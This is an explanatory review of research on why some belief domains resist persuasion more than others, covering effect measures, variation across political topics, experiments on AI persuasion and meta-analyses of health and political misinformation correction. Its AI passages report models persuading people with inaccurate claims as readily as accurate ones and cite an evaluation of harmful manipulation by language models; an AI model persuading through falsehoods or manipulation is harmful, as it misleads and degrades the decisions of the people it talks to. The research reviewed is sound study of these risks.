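# Why some belief domains resist persuasion more than others

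## What does it mean for a belief domain to resist persuasion?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Researchers in psychology, political science, economics and marketing have measured its effects since the early twentieth century, usually by giving one group a message and another group nothing or something neutral, then comparing the two. The effects vary widely between studies, partly because of the speaker, the audience and the wording. The subject also seems to matter, since people appear to give up some opinions far more easily than others.

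Persuasion researchers have studied the topic of a message less than the other elements of persuasion. Druckman (2022) points out in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* that the field's classical scheme covers what the speaker says and through which medium, but leaves out the topic. Here, a *domain* is a broad area such as health, finance or public policy, and a *topic* is one claim, policy or choice inside a domain, narrow enough for a researcher to ask people where they stand on it. Researchers infer a domain's resistance from measurements on a few topics, so the quality of the inference depends on which topics they choose.

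### Beliefs, attitudes and manipulation

Psychologists distinguish beliefs from attitudes. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a belief as a subjective probability that something has a certain property or relation, and an attitude as an evaluation of something as good or bad. "This vaccine often causes fever" expresses a belief, while "I am against this vaccine" expresses an attitude. "Belief domain" covers both.

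A common model, which Druckman sets out, links the two. It treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

Attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is how well the object does on attribute i, wᵢ is how much that attribute matters to the person, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose someone rates a planned housing development +4 for the economy and −2 for the environment, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Their attitude is +1. A message that convinces them the environmental damage is worse, lowering that rating to −4, brings the attitude down to 0. A message that only draws attention to the environment, raising its weight to 0.75, brings the attitude down to −0.5, so the person now opposes the development without having changed any belief about it. Two studies of the same topic can therefore find different amounts of persuasion because one measured factual beliefs and the other measured support.

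El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion broadly as influence that a person could in theory resist, which excludes coercion. This includes both *rational persuasion*, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and *manipulation*, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation. They acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach, for example, may cite good science on exercise and shame a client's body in the same conversation.

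Most experiments record whether people changed their minds, but far fewer record how they were persuaded. Beliefs in a domain might resist good arguments but yield to false urgency, or the reverse, so results on persuasion in general are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

### Resistance is not stability

*Resistance* means how little a belief moves under a given persuasive attempt, compared with a stated *baseline*. The baseline is what happens in a comparison group, whose members get no message, an unrelated one or a simpler one. Resistance differs from persistence, because an attitude can last over time without being able to withstand attempts to change it. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, include both qualities in durability, which is part of their definition of a strong attitude.

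Stable poll results are weak evidence that a topic resists persuasion. In *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) argue that stability depends largely on whether one looks at individuals or at the public as a whole. They expect an individual's attitude to change only when it is weak and something challenges it, so a weak attitude that goes unchallenged will look as steady as a strong one. Overall opinion can also stay steady while individuals change their minds, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Their main example is the USA Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened American surveillance powers. In experiments, individual support shifted with whether the question mentioned terrorism or civil liberties, yet a 2011 Pew report found that overall opinion had changed little in years.

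A short text can weaken even a near-universal belief about health. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports an experiment with 168 students and four health claims that students accepted as truisms, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 when students had read nothing about the claim and 9.94 after they had five minutes to read a 600-word attack on it. McGuire's explanation was that people avoid counterarguments to such beliefs, so they stay confident but have no practice in defending them. The students gave their answers in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the drop lasted.

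A belief can also resist for a reason that involves no stubbornness at all. Albarracín and colleagues describe a formula, which McGuire's work inspired, for how belief in a conclusion C depends on belief in a premise A:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

In an invented example, one person is 90% sure of A and would be 90% sure of C if A were true. This person has no other good reason to believe C, and so would be only 10% sure of it if A were false. Belief in C therefore starts at 82%, and a message that lowers belief in A to 20% lowers belief in C to 26%. A second person differs only in having independent grounds for C, and would still be 70% sure of it if A were false. This person's belief in C starts at 88%, and the same message, which again lowers belief in A to 20%, lowers it only to 74%. The second person's belief in C changes less because it has other support,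 and this person need not be any more closed-minded than the first.

### Four ways to measure movement

Researchers report movement in several units, and the choice can decide which topic looks more resistant. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, divide such measures into differences and ratios. Four come up repeatedly in research on persuasion:

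- The *difference in points* subtracts the baseline group's result from the treated group's. If 30% of treated people support a policy against 10% in the baseline group, the difference is 20 percentage points.
- *Standard deviation (SD) units* divide a difference by the usual spread of answers, which allows comparison across different scales. A shift of 5 points on a 0–100 scale is 0.25 SD if the standard deviation is 20, but 0.125 SD if it is 40. Opinions on a polarised topic pile up at both ends of the scale, so the standard deviation is large and the same shift in points looks smaller.
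- The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who do not, and the ratio divides the treated group's odds by the baseline group's. A value of 1 means no difference.
- The *persuasion rate* is the share of people not already at the desired outcome whom the message moves there.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give the formula for the last of these:

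f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares who show the outcome in the treated and comparison groups, e_T and e_C are the shares who received the message, and y_0 is the share who would have shown the outcome with no message. Researchers rarely observe y_0 and usually substitute y_C. In their example, a mailing raises voter turnout by only one percentage point. If 10% of the treated group received the mailer and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

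Now take two invented topics, and assume that everyone in the treated groups gets the message and nobody in the baseline groups does.

| | Baseline group | Treated group | Difference | Odds ratio | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.9 | 22% |
| Topic B | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.5 | 20% |

Measured in percentage points, topic B looks twice as resistant as topic A, and the gap looks wider still in odds ratios. (Topic A's odds ratio of 3.9 compares odds; the share of people who agreed with the message tripled.) Yet among people who did not already agree, the message persuaded about one in five on both topics. This persuasion rate was 22% for topic A and 20% for topic B, a difference too small to detect in a study of ordinary size. If agreement on topic B had risen to 62% instead of 60%, its persuasion rate would have been 24%, making it less resistant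 than topic A on that measure but still more resistant on the other two.

Such reversals happen with real data. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount an experiment in which a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12. The share who bought anything rose from 33.9% to 36.7% among infrequent customers and from 66.8% to 69.1% among frequent customers. The increase was larger among infrequent customers (2.8 points against 2.3), but the persuasion rate was higher among frequent customers (6.9% against 4.2%), because a smaller share of them were left to persuade.

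The persuasion rate is probably the most natural of the four measures for studying resistance, since it sets aside people who already agree. But it needs a yes-or-no outcome, and most attitude studies use scales. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that it also varies with the quality of the message and with people's *priors*, meaning what they already believed and how firmly. A later article, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true share of unpersuaded people whom a message moves. It is safest to check the baseline level alongside whatever measure a study reports, and to distrust any ranking of topics that holds on only one measure.

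### Why one domain might resist more than another

Three explanations recur in the literature. First, people who know a subject well may have counterarguments ready, or may have already heard the message's arguments (*pretreatment*), so the message adds less. Second, on topics tied to a party, a faith or a moral code, people may judge evidence by whether its conclusion suits their group rather than by its quality (*identity-protective reasoning*). Third, on some subjects people can check what a stranger or a chatbot tells them against a source they trust, such as a family doctor.

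A fourth possibility is that the difference comes from the study itself. One domain may have had a tougher comparison group or an odd selection of topics, and Druckman notes that researchers do not sample policy issues from any defined population. In studies of AI, the model's *safeguards* (training and filters that make it refuse or soften certain outputs) may also restrict it more in one domain than in another.

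These explanations are hard to distinguish by outcomes alone. Druckman points out that when a message fails, scholars tend to infer that the audience was protecting a conclusion it wanted to keep, although the message may have been unconvincing or the audience may have weighed it fairly against strong priors. Separating these cases requires an experiment that measures or manipulates the audience's motive.

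### Why the question matters for AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to think that a shortage of skilled persuaders no longer limits mass persuasion, at least in writing. Its four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders who had strong cash incentives. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be human or AI, and then rated their agreement again. The baseline group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

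AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested. Its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.6 over winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, who had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence relative to the baseline, and professional fundraisers increased them by 6.6 pence.

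AI seems to have the advantage because it says more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion. If so, the advantage should shrink among people who already know the arguments, and it did, modestly. AI led humans by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more.

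The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and most of the effect faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect among the people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A topic on which persuasion works at first may look fairly resistant by the following year.

AI's lead over humans also varied across the ten issues, from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A small lead may mean that the human persuaders did well on that issue, not that people resisted persuasion. The experiments also cannot rank domains, because all ten issues were public policy. Ranking domains requires a design like the one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which compared an AI model with one-sided information cards in public policy, finance and health. The odds ratios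 from that comparison showed that the model's power to change minds differed between the three domains.

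## How much do the effects of persuasion differ from topic to topic?

Akbulut and colleagues found differences between public policy, finance and health, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how much the effects of persuasion vary between topics within a single domain. If the effects often differ as much between two political topics as between politics and health, a gap between domains may only reflect which topics the researchers picked. Most of the relevant experiments concern politics, so we can best estimate the variation within a domain there.

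### People, topics and studies

The effects of persuasion vary in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- *Variation between people* occurs within one topic. The same message about the minimum wage might move Democrats more than Republicans.
- *Variation between topics* appears when researchers run the same experiment on several topics and the average effects differ.
- *Variation between studies* mixes differences in topic with differences in speaker, audience, message length, outcome scale and comparison group.

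Only variation in effects between topics is direct evidence about whether some topics resist persuasion more than others, and only if the messages on each topic are equally good.

Chance adds to all three. When researchers estimate an effect for each of several topics, each estimate has three parts:

estimate = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average effect across topics, u is the difference between this topic's true effect and that average, and e is sampling error from the limited number of participants. If τ is the standard deviation of u and s is the standard deviation of e, the variance of the estimates is τ² + s². A *random-effects* analysis calculates s from the sample sizes and removes its contribution, leaving an estimate of τ, the true spread.

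Without this step, chance can make some topics look more resistant than others. Suppose ten topics all have a true effect of 10 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. The lowest estimate will typically be about 4 points and the highest about 16, even though the topics are equally resistant.

### Small differences between people

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 nearly identical experiments run during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The researchers randomly assigned 34,000 people, in nationally representative samples, to watch either real campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on voting intentions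 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The effects also varied little across experiments, with an estimated true spread of 0.07 scale points for ratings and 2 percentage points for voting intentions. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to pro-Republican advertisements.

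This variation is small in absolute terms but not relative to the average. If the effects followed a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.07, about a quarter of the advertisements would have pushed opinion the wrong way. The estimate of the spread is uncertain, though, because Coppock and colleagues could not rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well. Messages that barely change opinions also leave little room for large differences between topics. All the advertisements were about presidential candidates, so the experiments can't show whether opinions on immigration are harder to change than opinions on taxes.

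In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) draws on a series of randomised experiments to argue that partisans on both sides respond to political information in general by updating their views in the same direction and by about the same amount, though the two sides may remain as far apart as before. He disputes the view, held by many scholars, that people reason their way around unwelcome information, so that it often backfires.

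If Coppock is right, persuasion affects different people by similar amounts, but its effects could still vary widely between topics. For example, a message on topic A could raise support by 2 points among both Democrats and Republicans, while a message on topic B raises it by 12 points among both. The two parties would move in parallel on each topic, but six times as far on topic B.

### Large differences between arguments

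The most detailed evidence that topics matter comes from *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021). Blumenau and Lauderdale chose 12 British policy issues, including a sugar tax, fracking and a third runway at Heathrow, but avoided the highest-profile ones. For each side of each issue, they prepared an argument in each of 14 styles, such as appeals to expertise, metaphors and personal attacks. They adapted many of the 336 arguments from speeches in Parliament.

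In the first experiment, 3,317 people read pairs of arguments about the same issue and picked the more persuasive one. From these choices, Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated a strength α for every argument, so that a larger difference in strength between two arguments meant better odds that the stronger one would win. They then split each strength into three parts:

α = δ + μ + ν

Here δ reflects how persuasive people found that side of the issue in general, μ is the average strength of the argument's style, and ν is the remainder specific to the individual argument. The remainder ν varied much more than the style average μ, so a style that works on one topic may fail on another. For example, comparisons with other countries produced one of the strongest arguments on nationalising the railways and one of the weakest on closing large shops on Boxing Day. An argument's strength varied much less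 with the reader's age, education or past vote, which fits Coppock's claim that people respond in similar ways.

People are poor judges of what changes their minds, so a second experiment measured opinions directly. Its 6,600 new participants each read a paragraph for and a paragraph against a policy. One group read the strongest arguments in favour and the weakest against, and the other read the reverse. Support for a sugar tax was 19 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second (95% interval 13 to 24). The difference was also above 10 points for Boxing Day closures, quotas for women on company boards, cannabis, rail nationalisation and fracking. It was smaller for the other six issues, and smallest for surveillance powers.

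Blumenau and Lauderdale found that opinion tended to move further in the second experiment on issues where the first had shown a wider gap between the best and worst arguments. Surveillance powers may have come last because the arguments about them were all of middling strength. So the differences between topics don't show that people hold their opinions on surveillance more firmly than their opinions on sugar. One could count a shortage of good arguments as a feature of the topic, but a better writer or AI model might come up with stronger ones.

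The experiment also had no control group that read nothing. The 19 points are the difference between two groups that the arguments pushed in opposite directions, so each group may have moved less than that from where it started.

### Differences between whole studies

The gaps between separate studies are much larger and much harder to explain. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that five opinion articles shifted attitudes on the policies they discussed by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month. That is about 8% of the scale, compared with about 1% for the presidential advertisements.

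People may hold their opinions of policies more loosely than their opinions of presidential candidates, but it is unclear how much of the gap between the op-ed and advertising experiments this explains, because the experiments differed in more than topic. An opinion article usually contains more argument than a campaign advertisement, and the op-ed experiments used convenience samples, whereas the advertising experiments used representative ones.

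Selective publication can exaggerate differences between topics. Coppock and colleagues point out that only four of their 59 estimates for candidate ratings would have been published if journals printed only statistically significant results. One of the four was large and positive, and the other three were negative. Theorists might then have invented reasons why those advertisements had such striking effects at those moments in the campaign. Researchers could make the same mistake when each topic has only one or two studies.

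Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can help only if the studies are similar enough to compare. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no significant overall difference between AI models and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations. The individual results varied a good deal, however, with an I² of 76%. This statistic is the share of variation between results that exceeds what sampling error would produce:

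I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

It is a share and not a size. A very small true spread can produce a high I² if the samples are large enough.

Hölbling and colleagues name domain as one possible source of the variation between studies, along with the choice of AI model and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors was significant by itself, but together they accounted for about 82% of the variation.

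That figure is based on only seven studies with 12 results. Six results were about politics, four were about health, one came from a quiz, and one came from a study of propaganda. All four health results came from single messages, whereas four of the six political results came from conversations, so the effect of domain is hard to separate from the effect of format. A model with several categories can also fit 12 results well by chance.

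The meta-analysis also measured how persuasive AI was compared with humans, not how much people's views changed, so it gives a reason to investigate differences between domains but doesn't measure their resistance to persuasion.

### Conversations with AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 707 political issues, far more than any of the studies above. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, as in the later experiments that compared AI with human debaters and canvassers.

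The researchers chose issues more systematically than is usual. They first picked ten with moderate public support, so that opinion had room to move in either direction. They drew the other 697 from topics on the website of the polling company YouGov and from a list of 15 main areas of political debate, for which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions. They left out topics about named individuals, so the results don't cover opinions of candidates.

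The average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. People in different parties may shift in the same direction by similar amounts, even if the size of the shift depends on people's initial views, partly because those who already agree have less room to move. A topic could therefore look less resistant to persuasion if most people initially disagree with the position being argued than if most already agree.

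The article reports average effects across issues but gives no figure for how much the effects vary from issue to issue. The 697 issues averaged at most about 110 participants each, too few to rank individual issues reliably. A random-effects analysis of the public data could still estimate the overall variation.

The article shows how much the effect depends on the persuader. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but trained differently after the initial stage, moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. If one study tested health with one model and another tested politics with a different model, a gap of 2 or 3 points between their results could come from the models rather than the topics.

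The effects of persuasion on behaviour seem to vary less by topic. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Each experiment used eight petitions. Compared with a non-political conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The paper describes the first experiment's results as fairly consistent across petitions.

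One result in the first experiment did depend on a single topic. Participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking repeatedly on a screen, and persuasion made them click more. When the researchers removed a petition on child poverty, this effect was no longer statistically significant.

The average effect rose by almost 7 points from the first experiment to the second, even though six of the eight petitions appeared in both. The second experiment used some newer models and a set of strategies designed to produce action. Changes in method can therefore shift results by several points even when most topics stay the same.

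### Two issues, four answers

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, report separate results for two American issues: whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that states charge their own residents, and whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

In the first experiment, AI models argued for lower immigration fees and against a higher minimum wage. Compared with a group that saw no political message, the models increased the share of people who took their side by 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. Opinion on the minimum wage looks clearly more resistant by this measure, but on the full five-point scale the shifts were 0.57 and 0.52 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

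People's starting views probably explain the disagreement. Before the conversation, average agreement was 2.8 out of 5 for the lower fees and about 4.2 for the higher minimum wage. A half-point shift moves many people near the middle of the scale into support, but it moves fewer people from firm support to opposition.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the models always argued against the participant's existing view. The table gives simple averages of their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

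| Issue | Model's position | Increase in share taking the model's side | Shift on five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fees for immigrants | For | 24.6 points | 0.73 |
| Lower fees for immigrants | Against | 6.6 points | 0.24 |
| Higher minimum wage | For | 16.5 points | 0.43 |
| Higher minimum wage | Against | 13.5 points | 0.64 |

The models shifted opinion more on immigration than on the minimum wage when they argued for the policy, but less when they argued against it. With both directions weighted equally, the share of people taking the model's side rose by an average of 15.6 points on immigration and 15.0 points on the minimum wage, so the direction of the argument mattered more than the issue.

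Even this difference mixes the direction of the argument with people's starting views, because those who heard arguments for the policy had opposed it and those who heard arguments against it had supported it. Supporters and opponents may differ in how open they are to persuasion. The models may also produce better arguments for liberal positions than for conservative ones.

The ranking of the models varied less between the two issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect on both, and Grok 4 had the smallest. A test on a few topics may therefore be better for ranking models than for predicting how persuasive a model would be on another topic.

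### An estimate for politics

Together, these studies allow only a rough estimate of how much the true effects vary between political topics. The British rhetoric experiment suggests an upper limit. Its 12 estimated effects all lay between zero and 19 points. Twelve values from a bell-shaped distribution typically span about 3.3 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the estimates was probably no more than 6 points. Removing a sampling error of about 3 points leaves a standard deviation of about 5 points at most for the true effects, and some of that came from differences in the quality of the arguments.

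The two American issues fit a similar limit. The first experiment found a gap of 6.7 points between them, which would be expected if the standard deviation across topics were about 5 or 6 points. The second found a gap of less than 1 point, after averaging the two directions, which would fit a much smaller standard deviation. Two issues are too few to settle the matter, but the fairly consistent results across petitions also suggest a modest standard deviation.

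If an AI conversation moves political opinion by about 10 points on average, a reasonable estimate for the standard deviation of the true effects across topics is 2 to 5 points. Two topics picked at random would differ by about 2 to 6 points on average. Opinion would move by less than half the average amount on roughly one topic in six if the standard deviation is 5, and on almost none if it is 2. The range of 2 to 5 is a judgement, not a formal confidence interval, because the studies behind it used different scales and few published results for each topic.

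The estimate applies to the kind of policy question researchers usually choose, which tends to divide the public without being among the most heated issues. Opinions of famous candidates probably resist persuasion more. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a short campaign video made by humans raised support for the lower fees by 13.5 points, whereas the 2016 presidential advertisements moved voting intentions by less than 1 point. The samples and outcomes differed, but both experiments compared a short video with a non-political one, so format explains less of this gap than of the gap involving the opinion articles.

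A spread of 2 to 5 points is large enough to distort comparisons between domains. If researchers represent politics by only two topics, their average could easily be 1 to 4 points away from the true average for politics because of which two they chose. The same problem would affect health or finance if topics there vary as much, but the political experiments can't show whether they do. Meta-analyses of research on correcting misinformation compare health and politics more directly.

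## Is health misinformation harder to correct than political misinformation?

In correction experiments, researchers tell people that a claim is false and then ask how much they still believe it. Two meta-analyses of such experiments seem to rank health and politics in opposite orders. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to Unring the Bell*, found that corrections worked better on health than on politics. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, found that among science-related claims, corrections worked less well on health than on other topics. They covered different kinds of claims and defined success differently, and neither meta-analysis is good evidence that beliefs are easier or harder to correct because they are about health.

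### Real claims and invented ones

Walter and Murphy combined 65 studies and reported correlations (r), where 0 means that the correction made no difference and a higher value means that it reduced belief more. The average was .27 for health, .18 for marketing and .15 for politics. With groups of equal size, a correlation converts to standard deviation units (d) as follows:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Corrections therefore reduced belief by about 0.56 standard deviations on health and 0.30 on politics.

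Corrections worked better on claims that researchers had made up than on real-world misinformation. The average correlation was .48 for made-up claims and .14 for real-world misinformation, or 1.09 against 0.28 standard deviations. That gap is about three times as large as the one between health and politics. It makes sense, since someone who has just read that a fictional politician took bribes has heard it only once and has no other reason to believe it.

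The difference between real and invented claims could by itself explain the difference between health and politics. Suppose results depended only on whether a claim was real or invented. Health would still average .27 if 38% of its studies used invented claims, and politics would average .15 if 3% did. The domain averages alone cannot rule this out.

Health had the largest effect of the three domains, but that effect was still below the average of .35 across all 65 studies. The remaining studies must therefore have found much larger effects.

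### The opposite result for science-related claims

Chan and Albarracín's analysis was narrower, including only false claims about scientific evidence or a scientific measurement procedure (Chan, 2023, *Reporting Summary*). This excluded much ordinary political misinformation, such as false claims about the cost of refugees and fake headlines about Donald Trump. "Politics" therefore covers different topics in their analysis than in Walter and Murphy's.

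They used *meta-regression*, which estimates how results vary with one feature of a study while holding its other features constant. The table gives the main results from a supplementary regression. They report that it showed the same pattern as their main regression. The numbers are differences in how well corrections worked, in standard deviations.

| Feature of the study | Difference | 95% interval |
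|---|---|---|
| Health topic | −1.32 | −2.32 to −0.33 |
| Political topic | +0.57 | −0.96 to 2.09 |
| Environmental topic | +0.02 | −1.20 to 1.24 |
| Politically polarised issue | −1.01 | −1.78 to −0.23 |
| People probably familiar with the topic | +1.19 | 0.43 to 1.95 |

The first three rows compare each domain with a leftover group of studies, not with one another. This group includes experiments on invented descriptions of strangers and on false test results. The −1.32 therefore doesn't mean that corrections worked 1.32 standard deviations worse on health than on politics. The estimate is higher for politics than for health, but the interval for politics is so wide that we can conclude little from it.

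Chan and Albarracín coded every health topic as familiar, so the health and familiarity figures have to be added together. For a health topic that is not polarised, they nearly cancel out (−1.32 + 1.19 = −0.13), so the regression predicts about the same success as for an unfamiliar topic in the leftover group.

These figures come from the original version of the article, which covered 74 reports and 205 effects. Chan and Albarracín later found mistakes in their effect sizes, and the corrected version covers 75 reports and 245 effects. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on a research methods blog, says the corrections left the article's major conclusions unchanged. However, the coefficients above and the corrected averages come from different versions of the data, so they shouldn't be presented as one set of results.

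The original regression's results also depended on how Chan and Albarracín handled missing data. The regression adjusted for how far the false claim had initially moved beliefs, but that figure was available for only 54 effects, so they estimated the rest statistically. When they used only the 54, the differences for polarisation and familiarity were no longer distinguishable from zero, and the regression produced no estimates for domains.

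### What counts as a successful correction?

The meta-analysis is best known for its overall finding, stated in the abstract, that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.19 standard deviations in the original version (95% interval −0.06 to 0.43) and 0.11 in the corrected one (−0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from pooling two different kinds of effect. Their preprint uses the original figures, and the published comment uses the corrected ones.

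To see what the dispute is about, take three groups and let B be each group's average belief in a false claim:

- B₀ is belief among people who never saw the claim.
- B₁ is belief among people who saw only the claim.
- B₂ is belief among people who saw the claim and then a correction.

Chan and Albarracín calculated two effects:

correction effect = B₁ − B₂

persistence effect = B₂ − B₀

Suppose belief in a false claim averages 20 out of 100 among people who never saw the claim, 60 among those who saw only the claim, and 40 among those who also saw the correction. The correction effect is 20 points (60 minus 40), and the persistence effect is also 20 points (40 minus 20).

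Chan and Albarracín then gave the persistence effect a minus sign and combined it with the correction effect into a "debunking effect". If the two have equal weight, the result is:

debunking effect = ½ × [(B₁ − B₂) − (B₂ − B₀)] = ½ × (B₀ + B₁) − B₂

The debunking effect equals zero when belief after the correction is exactly halfway between belief in the other two groups. In the example, it is zero even though the correction undid half of the damage. Simmons compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five pounds they failed to lose, and concluding that the diet did nothing.

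In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend combining correction and persistence into one measure. Only 28% of the experiments reported both effects, while 45% reported only correction and 27% only persistence, so combining them used more data. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from research on correction, and studies in which little misinformation persisted seemed to be missing from research on persistence. If so, the estimate of the correction effect alone is probably too high, and combining the two effects could offset some of the bias.

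The two sides agree about the facts more than the titles suggest. Chan and Albarracín put the correction effect at 0.39 standard deviations (0.28 to 0.50), and in an answer to Simmons Chan and Albarracín give a persistence effect of 0.34 (0.12 to 0.55). They also write there that nobody should read their average as meaning that corrections have no success. The total effect of the false claim, B₁ − B₀, is the sum of the correction and persistence effects, so a rough total is 0.73, of which corrections removed slightly more than half. (It is rough because the two averages come from partly different experiments.)

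Butler and colleagues are right that "not successful" is a misleading description of this result, though Chan and Albarracín are also right that removing half of a false belief leaves a problem. *Would I lie to you?*, an article on political misinformation, describes the same pattern as well established. Corrections generally lower belief in a false claim but leave it higher than if people had never seen the claim. People often rely on the claim even more when researchers test them indirectly, with questions that require an inference.

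Whether the combined average differs significantly from zero deserves little weight. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but found that the average became significant under some other methods of meta-analysis.

Researchers have also read the domain results in opposite ways. The reply by Chan and Albarracín quotes 52 papers that cite the meta-analysis. Porter and Wood (2024) cite the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections work better on political misinformation than on scientific misinformation. Albarracín and Granados Samayoa (2025) cite it as evidence that corrections work less well in politics than in health, which is the reverse of the regression's estimates.

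### Does the difference between domains survive?

Butler and colleagues' objection concerns the average, but pooling can also distort comparisons between domains if some domains have more persistence effects than others. They do. The supplement to the original article lists all 205 effects with their coding, which gives these totals:

| Domain | Correction effects | Persistence effects | Familiar topic | Polarised issue |
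|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 12 | 0 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Health | 51 | 19 | 70 of 70 | 59 of 70 |
| Environment | 26 | 0 | 26 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Other | 36 | 61 | 18 of 97 | 0 of 97 |

Suppose corrections undid exactly half the damage in every domain, so that each correction effect was +0.4 and each persistence effect, with its sign reversed, was −0.4. The average effect would then be 0.40 for politics and 0.18 for health, even though corrections worked equally well in both.

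Pooling the correction and persistence effects does not explain the whole gap. The simple average of the correction effects alone is 1.63 standard deviations for politics and 0.26 for health, so corrections reduced belief more in the political experiments than in the health experiments.

But the political experiments provide very little evidence about politics. All 12 effects come from two papers, and Chan and Albarracín coded all 12 as invented issues, unfamiliar to participants and not polarised. Eight come from Ecker and Ang (2019), who corrected claims about misconduct by left-wing or right-wing politicians. These eight range from −1.71 to 4.41, each based on about 40 people. Most of the health effects, by contrast, concern familiar and polarised subjects such as vaccines. Given Walter and Murphy's results, we would expect large effects for invented claims in any domain, so the difference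 between the health and political effects may have nothing to do with health or politics.

Regression can't separate these explanations because the features hardly vary within domains. Polarisation varies only within health, so once the regression controls for domain, its estimate for polarisation depends entirely on comparing 59 polarised health effects with 11 unpolarised ones. Two of those 11 effects (4.11 and 1.78) come from comparisons with just 28 participants.

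Familiarity varies only within the leftover group, and there it is correlated with the type of effect. Correction effects make up 14 of the 18 effects for familiar topics, but only 22 of the 79 for unfamiliar topics. Corrections may therefore seem to work better on familiar topics partly because researchers more often used the measure that makes corrections look more effective. The regression did not include the type of effect as a separate feature.

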